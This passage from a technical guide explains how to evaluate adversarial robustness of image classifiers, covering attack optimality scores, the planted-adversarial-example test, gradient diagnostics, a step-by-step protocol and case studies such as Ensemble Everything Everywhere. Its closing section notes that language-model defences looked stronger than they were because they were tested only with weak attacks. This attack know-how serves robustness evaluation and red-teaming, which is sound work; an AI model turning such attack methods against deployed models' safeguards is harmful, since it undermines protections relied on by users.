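optimality = (ρ·ε₀ − A) / (ρ·ε₀ − A*)

For example, if ρ = 0.9, ε₀ = 10 and A* = 3, an attack with A = 4.5 has an optimality of 4.5/6 = 75%. An attack that always finds the smallest known perturbation scores 100%. The reference is only the best result of the attacks tested, so adversarial examples that all of them miss don't affect the score.

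*Evaluating the Evaluators* reports that APGD's optimality on CIFAR-10 was 90.9% in AdvLib and 26% in ART. According to *AttackBench*, these figures are for the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the changes to all pixels. The gap was smaller for the ℓ∞ norm, with 97.5% in AdvLib and 77.5% in ART. ART starts the attack from five points by default, while the other implementations start from one, and the extra starts used up the allowed passes before the attack could search smaller perturbations. Extra starts can help an attack when more computation is allowed, so the gap does not mean that ART would overestimate robust accuracy by 65 points.

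The choice of loss mattered more on ImageNet. For the ℓ∞ norm, APGD scored 97% in AdvLib, which uses the DLR loss by default, and 39.1% in its original code, which used cross-entropy. An evaluation that uses APGD should therefore give the library and its version, the loss, and the numbers of steps and starts, because leaving these unspecified can change the result.

A few faults were easier to notice because they caused crashes. The original code for one attack crashed if some images were still correctly classified after its starting step, and Torchattacks' version of DeepFool could crash on certain labels. An attack that runs normally but performs badly is more dangerous. With no limit on how much it could change an image, ART's APGD for the ℓ∞ norm still failed on 5.5% of CIFAR-10 images, averaged over five models, while the original version succeeded on all of them. An unconstrained attack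 can therefore fail because of its code or settings as well as because of the model.

### Planting an adversarial example

The indicators cover known faults in gradient attacks. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a test that works for any type of attack. It alters the model so that each image certainly has an adversarial example within ε, then checks whether the attack finds one. For each test image:

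1. Collect the image and 999 random points around it, all at least 5% inside the limit ε. These are the inner points.
2. Plant an adversarial example by moving every pixel value up or down by the full ε, with each direction chosen at random.
3. Run all these points through the network and record the features that enter its last layer.
4. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the inner points and one for the planted example. Skip the image if the layer can't separate them perfectly.
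5. Rescale the new layer's weights so that its logits have about the same range as the original model's.
6. Run the original attack on the new classifier. Any point within ε that the classifier puts in the second class counts as a success, whether or not it is the planted one.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 0.95. The layers before the last one stay the same, so a discontinuous activation function or a preprocessing step obstructs the attack just as it did in the original evaluation. Rescaling the weights also preserves very large logits, which can make gradients vanish. According to *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, step 4 ruled out only a few images, all for one randomised defence.

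### How difficult the test should be

If the new classifier has too many adversarial examples, a weak attack can pass the test by luck. To measure this, the researchers also tried 400 random points around each image, half from inside the allowed region and half from its corners. If an attack does little better than this random search, passing the test is not evidence that it works.

More inner points make the test harder, and more planted examples make it easier. The difficulty also depends on where the decision boundary lies between the inner points and the planted example. Suppose a linear model adds 1 to the second class's score for each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 pixel values that moves by ε in the planted direction, and subtracts 1 for each that moves by ε the other way. The planted example scores 3,072, while the best of the 999 inner points scores about 100 and the best of 200 random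 corners scores about 150.

If the boundary lies halfway between 100 and 3,072, an attack that moves every value by ε must choose the right direction for about 76% of them. If it lies 99.9% of the way to the planted example, the attack can get only one direction wrong. Random search fails in both cases, but an attack that is good enough for the real model might fail only in the second. The published experiments used a setting of 0.999, which puts the boundary almost at the planted example.

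The paper recommends starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack finds nearly every adversarial example. If the attack can't do this on any version, it has failed. If it can, the last step is to check that random search does much worse on that version.

A comparison of three attacks on one defence suggests that making the test harder separates weak attacks from strong ones. On the real model, robust accuracy was 32.32% under the original PGD attack, 8.16% under APGD and 0.71% under FAB. As the test got harder, with the boundary moving closer to the planted examples, PGD and APGD succeeded less often, while FAB still found an adversarial example for every image.

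### Results on thirteen defences

The researchers applied the test to 13 published defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images for each. Eleven of the original evaluations failed it. Stronger attacks confirmed that all 13 evaluations had overestimated robustness by at least 12 percentage points. Two of the defences had not been broken before.

One of these two defences trains a classifier with guidance from a teacher network. The original attack found adversarial examples for only 4% of the images in the planted test. This low score led the researchers to discover that the evaluation code mistakenly let the network's normalisation statistics change during the attack. After they froze the statistics and increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the test score rose to 100% and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

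The second newly broken defence uses a detector to reject adversarial examples, so an attack must fool both the classifier and the detector. For such defences, the detector must accept the planted example. But if the detector accepts almost everything in the altered task, an attack that ignores it can still pass. The researchers therefore added an inverted test, in which the attack has to find a planted example that the detector rejects. The original attack ignored the detector and scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. An attack that took the detector into account scored 0.99 and lowered robust accuracy from 99% to less than 12%.

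Feature Scatter was one of the two defences whose flawed evaluations passed. Random search succeeded on more than 75% of its images even with 9,999 inner points, so the test was too easy to be informative. Gomes's comparison of FGSM and PGD directions did distinguish Feature Scatter from most other defences. The other evaluation that passed had used the model's predicted label instead of the correct one, so the attack could correct the model's mistake on images it already misclassified. This error has no effect in the planted test because the clean image always has the right label.

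According to the paper's abstract, the stronger attacks pass the test, but four of the 13 scored below 0.95. Those four still broke the defences, and their adversarial examples were valid whatever the test score. A low score therefore means the attack could probably be improved, and it casts doubt mainly on the results for images where the attack failed. The experiments took about 2,500 GPU hours, partly because every image needs its own classifier.

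### From the planted task to the real one

A passing score supports a robust accuracy figure only if an attack that can solve the planted task can also solve the real one. This is most plausible when the obstacles to the attack are in the layers that both tasks share. It is less plausible when they are in the original last layer, which the test replaces, or when they depend on having more than two classes.

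The example with classes A and B falls into the second group. The planted task has only one wrong class, so an attack can't use up its steps on a less promising one. The same attack could pass the six indicators and the planted test and still miss an adversarial example for class B. Attacking each wrong class separately, as MultiTargeted does, would check for this directly.

The real adversarial examples may also lie in directions where the network behaves differently from how it does around the planted one, which is at a random corner of the allowed region. The new layer learns to recognise the features the network produces there. A network could give useful gradients for this task but misleading ones for its original classes. The planted task may instead be harder than the real one, so failing it doesn't prove that the model lacks robustness.

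Defences with an unusual last layer need their own version of the test. For a defence that combines several output layers, the researchers trained an ensemble of two-class layers. For a defence that compares an image's features with a fixed prototype for each class, they kept two prototypes and trained a new layer to map features to them. A defence with dummy classes would need dummies in its planted task, because without them an attack that ignores the dummies could pass the test.

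## A complete evaluation, step by step

The checks described so far differ widely in how long they take. Counting zero gradients takes seconds, while the planted-example test needs a new classifier for every image. An evaluator saves work by running the quick checks first and going back as soon as one gives a bad result, because an attack that follows faulty gradients wastes all the computation spent on it.

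| Step | What to do | What sends the evaluator back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat model | Write down the norm, ε, the attacker's knowledge and the test images before any attack | An attack returns an image outside ε or the valid pixel range: discard its results and fix its code |
| 2. Gradients | On about 100 images, count gradients that are exactly zero and compute each gradient twice | Zeros: change the loss or use BPDA. Two different answers at one point: use EoT. Then repeat step 2 |
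| 3. Slices | Plot the loss and the margin, using an adversarial example for one axis if any attack has found one | Spikes or a plateau: return to step 2 |
| 4. Standard attack | Run AutoAttack, a long PGD run and a transfer attack, which uses examples computed on another model | An attack without the model's gradients beats those with them by more than a few images: return to step 2 |
| 5. Convergence and agreement | Compute the improvement in the last ten steps, the FOSC ratio r and the cosines between steps | The loss is still rising or the steps disagree: change the number or size of steps and repeat step 4 |
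| 6. Test of the attack | Run the planted-example test and check the indicators of attack failure | A score below 95%, or random search doing almost as well: go to step 7, or make the test harder |
| 7. Repair | Change one part of the attack at a time and record the robust accuracy after each change | A change improves neither the attack nor its test score: undo it and try another |
| 8. Second run | Repeat steps 4 to 6 with the repaired attack on all test images | A check still fails, or accuracy is still falling clearly: return to step 7 |
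| 9. Report | Publish the lowest figure with the checks behind it | Someone else can't reproduce the figure from the saved images: return to step 1 |

### Choices to make along the way

If the model makes random choices, the evaluator should decide in advance how many tries the attacker gets and include this in the threat model. Suppose a model misclassifies a perturbed image in 30% of runs. Its average accuracy on this image is 70%, but an attacker who can submit the image five times succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

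Robust accuracy under one norm is also a poor guide to robust accuracy under others. On ten CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard, Talluri found that accuracy under the worst of several kinds of change was 23.5 points lower on average than under ℓ∞ changes alone. Such a gap depends on the limit chosen for each kind of change.

Computing each gradient twice, in step 2, gives an estimate of how many draws EoT needs. Let c₁ be the average cosine between two gradients that come from independent single draws at the same image. If each draw adds independent noise to a common direction, two averages over T draws each have a cosine of about

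c_T = T·c₁ / (1 + (T − 1)·c₁)

With c₁ = 0.1, 20 draws give a cosine of 0.69, and reaching 0.9 takes 81 draws. With c₁ = 0.01, 20 draws give only 0.17, so an evaluator who uses 20 draws because other papers do may be following a gradient that is mostly noise. A high c_T shows that the average gradient is stable, but that gradient may still not lead to adversarial examples.

Twenty images are enough for the planted-example test in step 6 to expose a poor attack. An attack that finds the planted example 60% of the time would find it in at least 19 of 20 images in only about 0.05% of trials. Confirming that an attack is good takes more images, since even a perfect score on 20 is compatible with a true success rate of 86%.

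No result proves that step 8 is finished. A workable rule is to stop once the attack passes its tests and two further changes, such as a new loss and new starting points, have each lowered accuracy by no more than one or two percentage points. The two changes should differ in kind because repeating the same kind of change may have no effect.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

The defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* shows the value of nearly every step. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, without adversarial training. Their defence first turns an image into a stack of copies at four resolutions, from 32 × 32 pixels down to 4 × 4. It applies random noise, small shifts, and changes in contrast and colour to each copy. The noise has a strength of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three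 times ε. The defence then combines predictions from several layers of the network using a rule called CrossMax.

CrossMax is meant to stop an attacker from winning by fooling a single layer badly. It works on each layer's logits:

1. Subtract the layer's highest logit from all its logits, so that no layer can dominate.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer gives it, so that no class can win through one outlier.
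3. For each class, take the median over the layers, or the k-th highest score.

This rule hinders attacks that follow gradients. Suppose three layers score a wrong class at −1, −2 and −6 after the first subtraction. The second subtraction turns these scores into 0, −1 and −5, so the median is −1, which is the second layer's score minus the first's. To raise it, an attack pushes the second layer's score up and the first's down. Once the second layer's score exceeds the first's, the median becomes the first layer's score minus the second's, and the gradient reverses. The attack can then step back and forth across the point where the two scores are equal, while the third layer has no influence on the gradient. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe a similar effect as intended, in which the layer that supplies the k-th highest score changes as the attacker tries to raise that score.

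The defence therefore uses random draws and has a gradient that can switch suddenly, both of which should worry an evaluator at step 2. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) examined it in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, which they later corrected and renamed *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The results below come from the corrected version.

Their slice through the loss was spiky when the model made new random draws at every point. Fixing the randomness made the surface smoother, so the changing draws were one cause of the spikes. Averaging over draws with EoT smoothed the surface only partly. Ridges like the one in the CrossMax example would remain after averaging, because they can occur in every draw. At step 3, an evaluator would conclude that the attack needs EoT and that EoT alone may not be enough.

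AutoAttack left the defence with 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attack from the original evaluation passed the planted-example test only 60% of the time, far below the 95% pass mark. That was enough to reject the robust accuracy, even before anyone had a better attack. Zhang and colleagues then repaired the attack in stages.

| Attack | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | – |
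| PGD with more steps | 54.0% | 7.8 points |
| Transfer from a simplified model added | 32.6% | 21.4 points |
| EoT added | 27.5% | 5.1 points |
| Further tuning | 11.3% | 16.2 points |

Taking the better of two attacks for each image lowered the figure slightly further, to 10.9%.

EoT is the usual remedy for a random model, but it lowered accuracy the least here. An evaluator who had stopped after adding EoT would have reported more than twice the final accuracy. The largest drop came from attacking a simplified version of the model, which suggests that the way the model combines its predictions obstructed the attack more than its randomness did. But the size of each drop depends on the order of the repairs, so EoT might have lowered accuracy more if it had come first.

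Zhang and colleagues used 100 test images and ten runs. Repeated runs reduce the noise from the model's random draws but not the error from testing so few images. With 100 images, an accuracy of 11.3% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 19%. The sample is too small to detect a difference of a tenth of a point, but more than large enough to establish a fall of 50 points.

### Gradients that look meaningful

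One original argument for the defence was that attacks on it produced recognisable images. Perturbations against an ordinary network look like noise, but those against this defence resembled the class the attacker was aiming for. Researchers call gradients that produce such perturbations perceptually aligned. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed an "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis", which states that a model will be robust if adversarial attacks on it typically look meaningful to people.

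The repaired attack is strong evidence against judging robustness by whether perturbations look meaningful. The gradients can point towards features of the target class and still be a poor guide to the nearest adversarial example. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own experiments give another reason for caution. They generated recognisable images from ordinary pre-trained classifiers by building each perturbation as a sum of changes at several resolutions. If the choice of resolutions can make perturbations against an ordinary classifier look meaningful, their appearance is weak evidence of whether the classifier is robust.

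### A bug in the other direction

The first version of the attack paper reported a robust accuracy close to zero, and this figure was wrong too. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the error to the code that ran PGD in several rounds. Within a round, the code correctly kept each pixel within ε of the starting image. But each new round started from the previous round's result and measured ε from there. If x₀ is the original image and xₙ the result of round n, the code guaranteed only that

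‖xₙ − xₙ₋₁‖∞ ≤ ε, and therefore ‖xₙ − x₀‖∞ ≤ n·ε

When Fort reran the code, the largest change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. The default of 20 rounds allowed changes of up to 160/255. One published example had reached 83/255, more than ten times the limit, and the image was obviously damaged.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake, corrected the attack and added a separate script that checks the perturbations. This check belongs in step 1, and it takes one line:

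max over pixels of |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

The check should load the original images from the dataset and the final images from disk, because a check inside the attack can use the wrong starting image, as happened here. A 0% result on a new defence deserves as much suspicion as a 70% result.

More familiar bugs make a defence look too strong. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes a defence that a leading security conference accepted even though the figures in the defence's paper contained evidence that the evaluation was wrong. Changing one line of the evaluation code reduced the model's accuracy to 0%.

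### The response to the corrected attack

Fort argues that the defence remains meaningfully robust to attacks within ε. He points out that Zhang and colleagues attacked a demonstration version from a public notebook. When he attacked a stronger version, which combines predictions from all 54 layers of a ResNet-152, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed above 20%. He calls this figure preliminary.

This reply weakens the claim of near-zero robustness but not the claim that the first evaluation was far too optimistic. The original paper reported about 48% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 for a ResNet-152. If Fort's figure is only a little above 20%, an attack by one of the defence's own designers removed more than half of that accuracy. Fort's figure is also an upper bound, and the note reports no planted-example test of the attack. No independent group appears to have published a re-evaluation of the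 stronger version.

Fort also questions whether every successful attack should count. In a 2024 lecture, he showed the audience perturbed images of a house and the sea, along with a short list of classes. Most people took the house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the model did. He concludes that a change of 8/255 can sometimes alter what people see, so a model that changes its answer in such cases may not be making a mistake.

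The objection has some force, because the usual limit of 8/255 is a proxy for a change that doesn't matter to a person. But two images can't show how often this happens, and a short list of classes makes it easier for people to choose the attacker's target. A proper test would show people the clean and perturbed versions of a random sample of successfully attacked images and let them choose from all the classes. An evaluator who wants to exclude images that also mislead people has to write this into the threat model at step 1 and apply the same rule to every defence in the comparison. Under the standard threat model, all these images count as failures.

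### What each combination of results permits

By step 8, the evaluator has a robust accuracy and a set of diagnostics. In the table below, "high" means high enough that someone would want to claim robustness, and "good" means that the gradients are usable and the attack has converged and passes its own tests.

| Diagnostics | Robust accuracy | What one can conclude | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | High | The figure is a credible upper bound, and the model is probably about this robust. A different kind of attack may still lower it | The model with smooth slices on which MultiTargeted did almost five points better than PGD |
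| Good | Low | The model is not robust within this threat model, and the figure is probably close to the true one | The undefended network on which none of the six failure indicators equalled 1 |
| Bad | High | Nothing about the model's robustness. The attack needs repair | Ensemble Everything Everywhere at 61.8% |
| Bad | Low | The model is not robust, provided the adversarial examples are valid. The true figure may be lower still | k-Winners Take All at 9%, where the attack had not converged on some images |

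The two rows with bad diagnostics differ because a valid adversarial example counts even if a weak attack found it. A low accuracy with bad diagnostics is therefore enough to reject a claim of robustness, but not to rank two models. If model A has 20% accuracy and model B has 15%, but B's attack had better gradients to follow, A may be the less robust model.

Diagnostics often disagree. A low cosine between FGSM and PGD directions is not enough reason to reject a figure. A failed planted-example test is more serious because the attack missed adversarial examples that are known to exist. When the two disagree, the evaluator should give more weight to the planted-example test and run a transfer attack to see whether it breaks images that the main attack could not.

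### Current practice: an automated tool

Auto-ART, an open-source tool Talluri published in 2026, automates part of this sequence. It screens a model before attacking it, runs attacks under several norms, and reports the worst result as well as the average. The screening flags gradient masking when at least two of three signals exceed their thresholds: a measure called FOSC, the gap between white-box and black-box results, and the gradient's sensitivity to noise.

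The first signal shares its name with the first-order stationary condition but measures something else. Talluri defines it as

(1/N) · Σ ‖∇ₓL(xᵢ, yᵢ)‖₂

which is the average gradient length at the original images. It involves no attack and so can't show whether one has converged. The tool treats a value above 0.1 as a sign of masking. By this rule, Gomes's network with catastrophic overfitting, at 0.40, would rightly be suspect, but so would the undefended ResNet-18, at 0.25, which PGD breaks easily. The ballot classifiers with gradients of exactly zero would score 0 and look healthy. Someone who reads "FOSC" in an Auto-ART report should not compare it with values from Wang and colleagues or Li and colleagues.

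The tool's 92% success rate at finding gradient masking means that the screening caught 11 of 12 configurations already known to mask gradients. Talluri chose the threshold to reach at least that rate on the same 12, so the rate is weak evidence of how the tool would perform on new models, and it doesn't measure false alarms. Among the ten leaderboard models, the gradient-length signal exceeded 0.1 for the two least robust. The signal mostly rises as robust accuracy falls, so it may reflect how robust these models are rather than whether attacks overestimate their robustness.

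Screening before attacking and reporting the worst case are both good ideas. Auto-ART differs from the order above mainly in what it does after a warning. When it flags a model, it adjusts its choice of attacks and saves time by replacing an exhaustive search with a targeted one. A flagged model needs a better attack and a test of that attack, but the published pipeline includes neither a planted-example test nor a plot of the loss.

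### Current practice: a new defence

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report more diagnostics than many papers do. Their defence, oscillatory predictive learning, uses a network of coupled oscillators that start in random states. The network learns to predict one altered view of an image from another before it learns to classify. It never trains on adversarial examples.

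Because the model is randomized, they used AutoAttack's version for randomized models, which runs two forms of APGD with EoT over 20 draws. That version leaves out FAB and Square Attack, so they ran Square Attack separately. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255. Without an attack, the model's accuracy was 86.81%.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.80% |
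| PGD, 20 steps | 77.90% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 76.51% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10% |
| AutoAttack for random models | 76.63% |
| Transfer from an ordinary ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

Habibi and colleagues take two of these patterns as signs that the gradients are informative: Square Attack does worse than the gradient attacks, and PGD does better with more steps. Both are reassuring, but earlier examples showed how weak such signs can be.

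The last row matters most, because examples computed on an ordinary network, without any knowledge of the defence, succeeded more often than the white-box attacks. This is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed, so in the order above the evaluator goes back from step 4 to step 2. Habibi and colleagues report this result and accept that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the figure.

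Their own results lower the robust accuracy from the 76.63% in the abstract to at most 70.59%, slightly below the 71.29% of the best earlier random defence in their comparison. Counting an image as robust only if it withstands both attacks could lower the figure further. The transfer attack broke 16.22% of the test images and AutoAttack broke about 10.18%. If these were all different images, about 60.4% would remain, so the combined figure is between about 60.4% and 70.6%. The exact figure can be computed from a record of which images each attack broke, without running a new attack.

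The transfer results also leave the source of the accuracy gain unclear. Adding predictive training to the oscillator network raised accuracy by 11.65 points under AutoAttack (from 64.98% to 76.63%), but by only 3.54 points under the transfer attack (from 67.05% to 70.59%). The training may have mainly made the model's gradients harder to follow, or transferred examples may be too insensitive a test to detect a real improvement. A planted-example test on both networks would help distinguish these explanations.

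In the paper's table of extra experiments, two runs with identical listed settings have robust accuracies of 75.85% and 30.13%, a larger difference than the one between regular and unstable TRADES runs. Another run, with the randomness switched off, still had 76.81%. A model without randomness is much simpler to evaluate, because the standard AutoAttack with all four attacks applies to it and nobody has to choose a number of draws. The published diagnostics don't include a slice, a measure of convergence or a planted-example test, and this model would be a good one to try all three on first.

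### What a report should contain

A reader should be able to find these items without running any code:

- The threat model, including the rule for random models, and how the evaluator chose the test images.
- The attack library and version, the loss, and the numbers of steps, restarts and EoT draws.
- Accuracy without an attack, accuracy under each attack, and the share of images that withstood all of them.
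- The largest change to any pixel, as measured by a separate script.
- The share of zero gradients, the measures of convergence and agreement, and the same measures for a reference model.
- Slices for a few images chosen by rule and a few on which attacks disagreed, with labelled scales.
- The planted-example score of the final attack, next to the score of random search.
- Every repair, in order, with the robust accuracy before and after it.
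- The sampling error, and the attacks that the evaluator considered but did not run.

Papers leave out the list of repairs more often than any other item, though it may be the most useful. A figure that stayed at 55% through five different repairs is much easier to believe than one that fell from 80% to 55% with the last change. The evaluator should also save the adversarial examples, so that anyone can check within minutes whether they are valid and fool the model. Fort made this check only after getting access to a private code repository.

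### Language models

Few of the plots and gradient measures carry over directly to language models, because text consists of separate tokens that can't change by a tiny amount as a pixel can. An evaluator can plot the loss between the lists of numbers that represent two words inside the model, but most points on the plot correspond to no text. Relying on weak attacks is just as risky, though. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, found that defences for language models had looked much stronger than they were because their designers had tested them only with weak attacks. The steps that don't depend on making small changes to the input still apply: fixing the threat model in advance, checking that each reported success is valid, trying the attack on a model with a known weakness, and recording how the result changes as the attack improves.
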